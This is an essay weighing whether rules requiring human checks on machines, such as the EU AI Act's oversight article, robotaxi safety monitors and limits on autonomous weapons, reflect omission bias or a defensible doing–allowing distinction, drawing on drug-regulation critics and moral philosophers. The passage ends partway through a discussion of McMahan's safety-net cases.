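# Omission bias and the unseen costs of delay in demands for human oversight of machines

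## Two ways a rule on machines can cost lives

A human check is a rule requiring a person to approve, supervise or be able to stop a machine's individual decisions. The European Union has written one into its main law on artificial intelligence, American cities are debating whether to impose one on driverless taxis, and the Red Cross wants one for weapons. The usual argument for such rules is safety, since machines make mistakes, some of them fatal, and a person may catch them in time.

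Critics answer that people make fatal mistakes too. If a machine does a job better than the people who now do it, a rule that keeps those people in charge will cause more deaths than it prevents. Some critics also make the bias charge, the claim that support for human checks comes from omission bias and status quo bias. They say these two errors of judgement lead supporters to notice the deaths a machine would cause and overlook the deaths that continue without it.

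### Software, taxis and weapons

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products and AI for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

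The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the double confirmation for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. None of these requirements applies yet, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

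The New York City Department of Transportation's 2021 *Notice of Adoption* required every self-driving car on test to have a trained, licensed operator in the driver's seat, ready to take over if the technology fails. The company must also certify that the car will drive more safely than a human driver. That comparison counts the car, the operator and the safety procedures together, so a company can meet the standard with a car that would be dangerous on its own.

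Minneapolis nearly adopted a similar rule for driverless taxis. In October 2026 the city council passed an ordinance requiring each one to carry a human safety monitor who had a driving licence and earned at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council's attempt to override him got seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters cited danger on the roads and the thousands of drivers who might lose their work. Frey's spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). When Boston councillors debated a similar clause, *Red Flags for Waymo in Boston* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compared it to a British law of 1865 that required an attendant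 with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of a road locomotive.

The demand for human control over lethal force concerns autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines as weapons that, once someone has activated them, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when its surroundings match a general target profile, so the user cannot know in advance whom or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. The ICRC wants binding international rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those meant for use against people, and strictly limit the rest. In November 2026 it called on governments to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three days later, 128 countries agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years.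 A majority had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia are among the countries reluctant to accept one (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The person's role differs greatly from rule to rule. A stop button costs little until someone presses it, while a safety monitor must be paid for every hour the taxi is on the road. Double confirmation slows the machine to the pace of two people reading its output.

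The differences matter because a human check can do harm in two ways. The person may overrule the machine when the machine was right, or the check may make the machine so slow or expensive that hardly anyone uses it and the old way of doing the job continues. Frey complained about the second kind of harm, because a taxi company that must pay someone to sit in each car has much less reason to run the car without a driver. A check can also catch errors that would have killed someone, as its supporters hope, and in that case removing it would lead to deaths.

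### Four outcomes and two errors

An authority can let a machine work without a human check or hold it back, and the machine alone may turn out to be safer or more dangerous than the present arrangement, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Machine alone is safer | Machine alone is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | Fewer people die | Wrongful approval |
| **Hold back** | Wrongful delay | More deaths averted |

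Wrongful approval means allowing a system or drug that does more harm than good, and wrongful delay means holding back one that would do more good than harm. The definitions include drugs because people have argued for decades about the same problem in how regulators approve medicines. An authority can reduce both errors by getting better evidence, but if the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard of proof makes wrongful approval rarer only by making wrongful delay more common.

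Suppose that 100 people a year die with human checks in place, and that 60 a year would die with the machine working alone. Each year of delay then leads to 40 more deaths. If instead 140 a year would die with the machine working alone, each year after a mistaken approval also leads to 40 more deaths, so the two errors are equally large.

Suppose an official cares only about the expected number of deaths and thinks that adopting the machine would lead to either 60 or 140. If *p* is the probability that the true figure is 60, the expected number of deaths with the machine is 60*p* + 140(1 − *p*), which is below the 100 expected without it whenever *p* is above one half. She would therefore adopt the machine as soon as she thought it more likely than not to be safer. Anyone who asks for more assurance than that is giving extra weight to wrongful approval and should explain why.

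The official can count the 100 deaths that happen each year under the current arrangement, but she can only estimate the 60 under the machine until it has worked alone for long enough, and in enough places, for anyone to measure its death rate. If she approves a machine that kills 140, she will eventually see the mistake in the annual total, but holding back one that would have killed 60 leaves the total at 100, as in any other year.

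### Victims with names and victims without

The people who die during a wrongful delay are as real as anyone else, but nobody can know which of the 100 would have lived if the machine had been at work. The 40 in the example are statistical victims, people who can't be identified because their deaths show up only as a difference between two totals.

The 40 is also a net figure, because the 60 people a machine kills each year need not be among the 100 who would die without it. The machine might avoid every mistake that people make but make different ones of its own. It would then save all 100 and kill 60 people who would otherwise have lived. At the other extreme, all 60 might be people who would have died anyway, so the machine saves 40 and kills nobody new. In general, if *x* people die under both arrangements, the machine saves 100 − *x* and kills 60 − *x* who would otherwise have survived,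 a difference of 40 whatever *x* is. The value of *x* therefore matters to someone who cares whom a decision kills, and how, but not to someone who only counts deaths.

Victims of wrongful approval are usually easier to find than victims of delay. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, investigators have a place, a time, a vehicle and a record of what the software did. The law often requires companies to report such crashes. New York's rules, as NYC DOT set them out, give a company four hours to notify the city of any test-car crash that causes death, injury or damage. No company could report a crash that its car would have prevented if it had been on the road. Reporters can visit the family of someone killed by a driverless car, and a lawyer can sue on the family's behalf. A family that loses someone in a crash with a human driver has no reason to think of driverless cars, even if one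 would have prevented the death.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. If a machine slightly raised the death rate in an intensive care ward, no doctor could tell which patients had died because of its wrongful approval and which would have died anyway. A victim of delay can also be very visible, such as a patient who dies while asking for a drug that regulators approve a year later. The visibility of a death depends on how directly people can trace it to a decision. For car crashes, this usually makes the victims of approval more visible than the victims of delay.

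### Two biases that can pull apart

Omission bias means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, where nothing justifies the difference. An official with this bias gives the 60 deaths too much weight because they would result from her approving the machine, while the 100 would result from her leaving the existing rules in place. Suppose she counts each death after approval as *w* deaths under the existing rules. She will refuse the machine if 60*w* exceeds 100, which happens when *w* is greater than about 1.67. A fairly mild bias would therefore be enough to keep the more dangerous rules in place.

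Status quo bias means favouring an arrangement because it is the present one. An official with this bias keeps the human check only because it is already there. If the machine had worked alone for ten years, she would want to keep that arrangement too, and would be suspicious of anyone who proposed adding a person.

In the example, status quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse because both favour keeping the check, which is already in force and takes an act to lift. They favour different choices when a permit expires. New York's permits for test cars last one year, and NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* lists one for eight cars from the driverless-taxi company Waymo that ran to 31 March 2026. When such a permit runs out, someone has to sign a renewal to keep the cars on the street. Status quo bias favours signing, since the cars are already part of the traffic, while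 omission bias favours letting the permit lapse, since any crash after the renewal would result from signing.

In Minneapolis, the biases would have divided the other way. Waymo was testing there with people behind the wheel and had not begun to take customers. No state law settled the question, so the council had to act to keep driverless taxis off the streets. A council member who wanted only to keep the streets as they were would have voted for the ordinance. One who wanted only to avoid causing harm through her own acts might have hesitated, because any deaths the taxis would have prevented would then result from her vote.

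Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told reporters after the November talks that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, and that delay in making binding rules put civilians at risk. She argues, as the critics do about driverless cars, that people will die while governments wait. But she wants governments to act and change the present state of affairs to secure human control, and neither bias, taken simply, would lead anyone to that position. Critics who allege bias therefore need to identify which one is at work in a given case, because the many experiments in which psychologists have demonstrated one bias do not by themselves establish the other.

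### What the word "bias" adds

Both definitions contain a judgement as well as a description, because calling a preference a bias implies that there is no good reason for it. If a survey found that people preferred 100 deaths under human checks to 60 from a machine alone, that would not be enough to show that they were biased, because they might have a reason that the survey did not cover.

A similar difficulty arises with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It is the one bias that the AI Act mentions by name, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. It affects the people who carry out human checks, whereas the charge of omission bias concerns the people who demand them. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias would be hard to prove in a particular system, partly because for many decisions nobody can establish what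 the correct, unbiased answer would have been. With omission bias, that answer is partly a moral one, because judging whether an official gives too much weight to deaths that follow from her own acts requires a view of how much weight is right.

Defenders of caution offer two main reasons for the preference. The first is moral. Causing a death may be harder to justify than failing to prevent one, and if so, some value of *w* above 1 is correct and the official is making no mistake. The second is that a new machine might do something that nobody has foreseen or that nobody could undo. Both reasons can be bad, or good but taken too far, and much of the dispute is over which. Other reasons for caution are unrelated to these two. A Minneapolis council member who wants safety monitors in order to protect drivers' jobs isn't showing omission bias, though she may be wrong about the jobs, or wrong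 to rank them above the lives that driverless taxis might save.

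## The case that human checks cost lives nobody counts

The charge of bias goes back to *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen*, an 1850 essay by the French economist Bastiat. He argued that a law or an institution has a series of effects, and that people see only the first. His best-known example is a shopkeeper's broken window. People see the glazier earn money from the repair but overlook the shoemaker, who loses a sale because the shopkeeper has spent his money on glass. Bastiat wrote that a bad economist looks only at the visible effect, while a good one also considers the effects that have to be foreseen. His advice applies equally to a new machine and to a rule that holds it back, since both have effects that are hard to see.

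### From lost sales to a graveyard

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, applied the same reasoning to deaths. In remarks that Econlib reproduces, the economist Milton Friedman imagined an official who rejects a drug that might have saved millions of lives. He said nothing would happen to the official because nobody would ever know about those lives. The lawyer Sam Kazman made a similar point in about 1990 in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*. If a drug the FDA has just approved will start saving lives tomorrow, he asked, how many people died yesterday waiting for it? He thought wrongful approval and wrongful delay were equally serious for public health, but called the victims of delay invisible to politicians and the press.

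The phrase "invisible graveyard" goes back at least to May 2009, when The Washington Times (2009) quoted Bart Madden, a researcher who wanted patients to get new drugs sooner. He said that denying them access had produced "an invisible graveyard of enormous size". Madden may well have coined the phrase. Milt Rosenberg's *The Invisible Graveyard* (2018), the online notes to a 2010 radio interview, credits him with it. Madden had made much the same case without the phrase in *Breaking the FDA Monopoly* (2004). By 2018, the economist Walter Williams was treating it as an established term and defining it for newspaper readers in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*.

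In 2004 Madden had called the harm done by delaying revolutionary medicines "currently unknowable". He proposed letting patients buy drugs that had passed only the first safety tests, partly because their results would help to reveal that harm. Five years later he was sure that the graveyard was enormous. The newspaper's example of a victim, however, was a visible one. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with cancer, died after she, her parents and her doctor had spent seven months trying to get her an unapproved drug.

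The new phrase also changed the tone of the argument. Bastiat had asked readers to work out consequences, but the word "graveyard" suggests deaths that can be counted, and perhaps someone to blame for them.

### The argument in five steps

For a human check, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. The machine, working alone, causes fewer deaths than the present arrangement.
2. The human check delays the machine or makes it worse.
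3. The people who impose the check are answerable for the deaths that follow.
4. Nothing favours the check except that its victims are unseen.
5. So the check is wrong.

Few critics write out all five steps, and most are attacking regulation in general, of which human checks are only one kind. But their work contains the steps, and anyone who accepts the first four will find it hard to reject the fifth.

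Testing the first premise requires comparing the machine alone with the people who now do the job, on the same roads or with the same patients. A machine that is safer on average might still be more dangerous in snow or with children, so the premise may hold for some uses and fail for others. The premise also has to be reasonable to believe when the authority decides. Evidence that arrives ten years later can show that a refusal was a mistake, but not that it was unreasonable at the time.

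For the second premise, critics must show that the machine would have come into use sooner, or worked better, without the check. Kazman simplifies his estimate by counting only the months between a company's application and the FDA's decision, when the agency is plainly what keeps the drug off the market. The delay caused by a human check on a machine is seldom so easy to isolate. A taxi company might stay out of a city because it would have to pay safety monitors, or because of the weather, the price of insurance or a shortage of cars. Critics also have to subtract the deaths that human overseers prevent by catching the machine's errors.

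The third premise is moral, and Kazman defends it in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*. When the FDA approves a drug, he writes, nobody has to use it, but when the agency refuses a drug, nobody can. He calls this "a huge ethical difference", and it is a good answer to the defence that a cautious official merely fails to save people. An official who refuses a drug is less like a bystander who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning man than like someone who stops other people from throwing one.

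Kazman's point is strongest when people have chosen the risk they run, like a patient who takes an unproven drug because nothing else has worked. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the street with driverless taxis, so approving the taxis forces a risk on them. The contrast between permitting and forbidding is therefore less sharp for many machines than for medicines.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise, which is true only if every other reason for the check fails. Critics often support it by explaining why officials are too cautious, usually citing the blame that follows a visible death. That explanation may be correct but insufficient, because an official who fears blame can still be right that the machine needs checking.

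Klein and Tabarrok took a more direct approach in *Do Off-Label Drug Practices Argue against FDA Efficacy Requirements?* (2008). A company must prove to the FDA that a drug works for its first use, but American doctors may then prescribe it "off label", for conditions the FDA has not approved it to treat, without such proof. They examined how doctors defended this arrangement and asked whether many of the answers showed a bias towards the status quo. A doctor who wants to keep both the proof requirement and the freedom to prescribe off label does owe an explanation. One might be that by the time anybody prescribes a drug off label, other patients have taken it and its dangers are better known.

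The critics also argue for leaning towards approval. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that wrongful approval tends to correct itself, because a harmful drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews, whereas refusing a good drug causes no identifiable problem. Tabarrok makes the same point in the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), writing that researchers keep studying a drug after approval but usually stop if the FDA rejects it. If he is right, asymmetric caution, which demands stronger evidence for a new system than for the old one, errs in the wrong direction. His argument depends on somebody noticing the harm and being able to stop it. Both are likely when a drug causes a rare and striking injury, but less so in a case like the intensive care ward.

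### From driverless cars to laws on AI

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, has applied this reasoning to AI for several years. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he conceded that the harm from inaction can be hard to quantify, but argued that applying precaution rigidly would plainly leave a society worse off. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he contrasted the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers treat a new system as guilty until someone proves it innocent, with "permissionless innovation", which he prefers and which reverses that presumption.

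The comparison with a trial is evidence against the idea that Thierer only wants both errors weighed equally. Courts presume innocence because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they knowingly accept more wrongful acquittals. Under Thierer's default, an official who cares only about expected deaths would have to allow a machine she thought was probably more dangerous, unless someone had proved it was. This default favours approval, which needs as much justification as favouring refusal would.

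The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety* that if people may try only what they already know to be safe, they will try fewer new things, and existing hazards will go on doing harm that repeated trials might have reduced. The magazine Reason has applied his argument to AI in medicine and driving. On this view, trying a machine is useful even when it turns out badly, because people learn from the trial.

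Thierer's most detailed example is the driverless car, which he and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier discuss in the Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a national framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety campaigners warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Unions, trial lawyers and insurers also objected, and the effort failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024. Frazier and Thierer write of an "invisible graveyard" and say earlier adoption would have saved many lives.

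They admit that the bills would not have prevented all those deaths. The number of lives saved would have been roughly 278,000 times the extra share of driving that the bills moved to driverless cars, times the proportion by which those cars cut deaths per mile. If the cars were 80 per cent safer, moving 1 per cent of driving to them over those seven years would have saved about 2,200 lives, and moving 10 per cent would have saved about 22,000. Either number would be a strong argument for passing a law. But the number depends almost entirely on how fast companies could have built and deployed the cars, which can't be worked out from the count of road deaths.

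Frazier and Thierer believe that the evidence was already clear in 2017, though they also appeal to what "we know today". They want policy to be based on real-world results. That rule would have been hard to follow in 2017, because the only way to get most of those results was to let the cars drive.

Frazier and Thierer move from roads to more than 1,500 proposals for AI laws then pending across the United States, many of which, they say, assume that the status quo is worth maintaining. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. The argument about cars is hard to extend this far. Road deaths are counted every year, and a driverless car does the same job as the driver it replaces. The proposals they list include controls on chatbots' speech, limits on algorithmic pricing and taxes on robots, and for most of these there is no death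 rate to compare. Critics have to establish the first premise separately for each use of AI, and the success of driverless cars is little help with that.

Medicine is a closer match, since people die while waiting for treatment. Brian Williamson, a technology-policy consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the EU's AI Act adds requirements to uses of AI that other laws already regulate, and that the added delay will cause deaths. He cites a study in which an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raised the risk of death by 17 per cent, and a twelve-week delay by 26 per cent.

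Those figures show the danger of late surgery. To connect them with the AI Act, someone would have to show that the Act delays a particular system, how long the delay lasts, and how many weeks sooner patients would have surgery if hospitals had that system. Williamson says only that *if* AI lowers costs and improves access, safety will improve. And since the Act's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force, any delay so far must come from companies preparing for the rules or worrying about them.

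Williamson is less hostile to human checks than his conclusion suggests. He wants the same safety standard for machines and people, and accepts that a driverless car might start with a restricted licence, like a new driver. He treats AI that prescribes medicines without human involvement as a more complicated case. Junior doctors work under supervision before they work alone, so a human check that ended once an AI had proved safe would seem to fit his principle.

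### Counting deaths and calling them killings

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made two versions of the argument in nearby passages of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* quotes him writing that AI can save lives "if we let it", and giving car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as causes of death that it could fix. He then writes, as 404 Media reports, that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when a blocked AI would have saved them is "a form of murder". In January 2026 his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a podcast episode about the manifesto.

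The modest version of the argument is that anyone deciding on a rule should count the deaths it allows as well as the deaths it prevents. Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute asks for something similar in a 2025 paper on the opportunity costs of state and local AI rules. This version is hard to dispute. The strong version is that people who cause delay have done much the same as people who kill.

Evidence that unseen victims exist, and that officials overlook them, supports the modest version, but it doesn't show that a particular check causes more deaths than it prevents. The earlier machine would cut deaths from 100 a year to 60 by working alone. Suppose a human check would delay it for one year, but would then reduce deaths to 50 a year because the overseers catch some of its errors. The check would lead to 40 more deaths in the first year and 10 fewer in every later one. After five years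 both policies would have led to 300 deaths, and from then on the check would be ahead. If the overseers instead made the machine worse, so that 70 people a year died, the check would never make up for the extra deaths in the first year. An official who follows the modest version has to make this calculation, and she may end up keeping the check.

Even when a check causes more deaths than it prevents, that doesn't settle how badly its supporters have acted. People usually reserve "murder" for someone who means to kill, or at least to do serious harm, and a council member who votes for safety monitors is trying to prevent deaths. If she ignored good evidence, negligence would be a more natural charge. The best support for calling it murder is Kazman's point that a regulator stops other people from helping. That makes her more responsible than a bystander, but we would need a further argument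 to show that she is as responsible as a killer.

Andreessen's wording creates another difficulty because it refers to AI that was "prevented from existing", whereas a drug awaiting approval already exists and patients have taken it in trials. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. Williamson's article partly answers the first question, since a rule can cause a delay that nobody wanted. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer, because nobody can measure whether an AI that was never built would have saved more people than it killed.

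## The case that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it

An official who gives extra weight to the deaths a machine would cause may be following a moral principle. According to the doing–allowing distinction, causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent equal harm. If that is correct, the critics' fourth premise is false, because the human check has something in its favour besides the invisibility of its victims. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results alone, reject the distinction. Almost all their opponents accept it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, but they disagree about how to draw it and why it matters.

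### The man on the road

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot compares two rescues. In Rescue I, people driving a jeep to save five others from the rising tide hear of one man in danger somewhere else. They don't have time to save him too, so they leave him to die, and Foot thinks they are right to. In Rescue II, the man is stuck on a narrow road, and the jeep can reach the five only by driving over him. If the jeep stops, he will be safe and the five will drown. Both cases are a choice between one death and five, but Foot thinks the rescuers may drive on only in the first.

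Foot explains the difference by asking who started the sequence of events leading to each death, which she calls a fatal sequence. In Rescue I, the rescuers allow a sequence that began without them to continue, while in Rescue II they would start a new one. This distinction differs from the one between acting and not acting. Turning off a patient's respirator is an act, but she thinks it is morally no different from allowing him to die. The moral problem would be the same if respirators had to be switched on again every morning, so that a doctor could end treatment by doing nothing.

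Foot thinks the distinction matters because people have two kinds of rights. A right to non-interference gives everyone else a negative duty to leave a person alone, while a right to goods or services gives somebody a positive duty to provide them. Interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help, so the needs of the five can override the man's claim to be rescued without overriding his claim not to be run over.

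Another of Foot's examples is closer to an official's decision about a machine. She says that nobody may knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. A machine that saves 100 people and kills 60 others seems to be the same kind of case. But Foot also allows a railwayman to switch a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one, because he diverts a danger that already exists. Similarly, she says, we could not start a flood to stop a fire, but we could divert a flood to where fewer people would drown.

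Whether a machine creates a danger or redirects an existing one depends partly on whom it kills. If *x* of the 60 people killed by the machine in the earlier example would have died without it, the machine kills 60 − *x* people who would otherwise have lived and saves 100 − *x*. Suppose the official counts only those new victims as harmed by the machine, and treats each of their deaths as *w* times as bad as a death it prevents. She will refuse the machine if *w*(60 − *x*) is greater than 100 − *x*. When *x* is 0, this requires a *w* above 1.67, as before. The threshold rises to 2.33 when *x* is 30 and 5 when *x* is 50, and when *x* is 60 no weight is high enough. Someone who won't drive over one man to save five has a *w* of at least 5. If she applies the same weight to machines, she will refuse this one unless at least 50 of its victims would have died anyway.

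### Why a person's body is his own

Foot appeals to a widely recognised difference between rights. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, tries to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. He asks what would follow if people were allowed to kill a man whenever others would gain more than he would lose. The man would have no real say over his own body, because the balance of gains and losses would settle every case, even those in which he survived. His body would in effect belong to the community. Quinn concludes that something belongs to a person only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.

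Quinn also draws the line differently from Foot. He thinks people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or that of some object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a train passenger who is on the way to save some drowning people and sees somebody tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run in order to reach the people drowning. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person on the track, since the train acts as the passenger's agent. By the same reasoning, a company that sends out a driverless taxi to earn fares could not say that it had merely allowed the taxi to hit someone. Fiona Woollard is more cautious about designers and users of machines. She argues that whether they do harm or merely allow it depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish.

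Frances Howard-Snyder found a gap in Quinn's defence. Quinn shows that some rights must take priority if people are to own their bodies, but she thinks his reasoning would equally support other rankings, such as placing rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

Woollard uses the idea of imposition to try to explain why doing harm is worse than allowing it. Imposition happens when one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what properly belongs to another. Someone who does harm imposes on her victim, because a chain of events runs from her behaviour to his body or belongings. A morality that forbade her to allow harm would also impose on her, because she would have to put her own body and belongings at other people's service. Woollard argues that people need protection from both impositions, and so need a rule against doing harm and a permission to allow it.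 In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Woollard (2024) also insists on analysing the distinction before judging whether it matters. The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) argues that her analysis seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm.

Half of Woollard's defence protects a private person's freedom to use her own body and property as she likes. That half is hard to apply to human checks, because an official who decides what machines a whole city may use has no such freedom to protect.

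### Two cousins in a bath

In 1975, James Rachels used a pair of stories to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones had behaved as badly as Smith. If most killings are worse than letting die, he said, that must be because of something else, such as the killer's motives. In *Killing and Starving to Death* he applied this conclusion to famine, maintaining that "letting die is just as bad as killing" while admitting that this may at first seem wildly implausible.

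Foot replied that Smith broke a negative duty, while Jones broke a positive duty to save the boy, based on charity and the special care that adults owe to children. Jones had no reason for neglecting that duty. The two wrongs may be equally bad in this case, but that doesn't mean the duties are equally hard to override when there is a good reason to do so, such as the need to save five drowning people. She also thought murdering someone for the price of a winter coat was plainly worse than buying the coat with money meant for Oxfam.

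Quinn's answer, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates how hard an act is to justify from how blameworthy it is when unjustified. The police can enter a home without the owner's permission on grounds that would never excuse an ordinary citizen, but if they break in without such grounds, they act at least as badly as a burglar. Killing may likewise be harder to justify than letting die, even if an unjustified letting die is just as wicked. This distinction is useful to an official because she isn't in Jones's position. She has reasons for delaying a machine, and the dispute is about whether they are good enough.

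Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, also found a fault in Rachels's inference. The inference depends on the assumption that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor, as though killing added a fixed amount to an act's wrongness. Kagan asked why the factors should add up when they might multiply or combine in some other way. A factor that multiplies can make no difference in one case and a large difference in another.

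Kagan objects that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it breaks down when people try to define it. One natural test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. A king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him, though he only let him die. Another test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had reacted differently, but this removes the distinction altogether. If a woman drowns, a different reaction from the man beside her would have saved her life, whether he pushed her in or only watched when he could have saved her.

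Foot, Quinn and Woollard avoid that objection by asking how the agent's conduct led to the harm, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Their approach also exposes a limit in the idea of an invisible graveyard, because comparing the number of deaths with and without a rule shows that the rule mattered, but not whether the people who made it caused the extra deaths or allowed them.

Even if the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it can be defined, we can still doubt how much it can outweigh. Near the end of a 1993 article, Jeff McMahan considered someone who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He asked whether how she acts on that one occasion can really matter more than the additional life lost if she refuses. Quinn's point about ownership is a partial answer, since all three people have reason to value the one person's say over his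 own body. But that does little for the two who die, and the answer gets weaker as their number grows. Perhaps for that reason, most modern philosophers who forbid killing for the greater good allow it when enough lives are at stake. Kagan has suggested that a low threshold might permit killing one person to save ten. A machine that saved 100 people and killed 60 others would fall far short of that threshold, because it would save fewer than two people for each one it killed.

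### A government that always chooses

Even people who accept the distinction may doubt that a government can use it. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that it can't. They begin with studies in which each execution appeared to prevent murders, about eighteen by the leading estimate. They ask what a government should do if the findings are right, without vouching for the studies, which other scholars have attacked. Opponents of the death penalty usually answer that the state carries out an execution but only fails to prevent a murder that an execution would have deterred.

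Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government always has some policy on murder. It can choose laws with or without the death penalty, and keeping its current laws is as much a choice as changing them. They imagine an absolute monarch who has written every rule on homicide, self-defence and prison, and who then claims a private person's liberty not to intervene when her subjects kill each other. Her claim would be absurd, because she has already set the terms on which they live. One of the best reasons for excusing individuals who fail to help is that a general duty to help would take away their liberty. Officials can't plausibly say that their own liberty suffers when citizens ask for protection.

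The argument applies more easily to machines than to executions, and Sunstein and Vermeule mention rules on car and drug safety. An official who leaves a human check in place has chosen it, and can't excuse the deaths that follow by saying she did nothing. But Sunstein and Vermeule also say that rejecting this excuse "only begins the analysis". They think a state can defend requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials by arguing that false convictions have much worse consequences than false acquittals. An official could similarly defend asymmetric caution if she could show that wrongful approvals have worse consequences than wrongful delays.

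Carol Steiker's *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, the best-known reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, is less helpful to supporters of human checks than its title suggests. Steiker objects to extending their general premise about government from civil regulation to criminal justice, not to the premise itself. An execution is a deliberate killing, which she thinks is worse than knowingly or recklessly letting other people kill. It is also a punishment, which can be unjust in ways that other deaths are not, for instance by being out of proportion to the crime. Approving a driverless taxi is an act of civil regulation, and nobody approves one in order to kill pedestrians. Her objections therefore do not undermine the premise where most human checks apply, though they may matter for weapons, which armies do use to kill on purpose.

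Youngjae Lee offers a better defence in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011). Lee agrees that a state can't help acting, but says this defeats only the contrast between acts and omissions. Foot's question about who started the fatal sequence still makes sense. A state that executes a man stands in a different relation to his death than to a murder it failed to deter.

Lee doubts, however, that the difference between killing and letting die is enough to excuse the state. In his variation on the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prison guard offers to free five children if Sophie shoots a prisoner. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. But if they are her own, Lee thinks her duty to protect them may override her duty not to kill. A government also has a duty to protect its people, so the official owes protection to those who die during a delay. This weakens any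 defence of a human check that relies on the difference between killing and letting die.

Lee resists the conclusion that whatever saves the most lives is obligatory. He gives the example of Congress, which repealed the federal speed limits in 1995. One study attributes 12,545 deaths over the following decade to the repeal. If a government kills everyone who dies because of its choice of policy, then Congress killed those people and an absurdly low speed limit might be morally required, but few people believe either claim. Anyone who rejects the claim about Congress can hardly call a council member a killer because her vote kept driverless taxis off the streets.

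### Blocking someone else's rescue

The speed-limit case is favourable to officials in one respect, because Congress only stopped forbidding something, and it was drivers who then killed people. An official who imposes a human check is forbidding something that might have saved lives. As Kazman argued about drugs, she is stopping other people from helping, and many philosophers who accept the doing–allowing distinction count at least some of that as doing harm.

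Philosophers usually use cases in which someone removes a safety net to discuss whether stopping a rescue counts as causing harm. In one of McMahan's, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy didn't light the fire or push the man, but he seems to have killed him. In another case, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and that the accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save the lives of people in a poor village. The man telephones to stop the payment. He too has acted to prevent a rescue, but he seems only to have let the villagers die.

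According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that removing a protection counts as merely allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and if it either needs more from him to continue or has not yet begun to work. The money meant for the villagers was the man's own and had not reached them. The net was the firefighter's, and it would have caught the jumper without further help from anyone.

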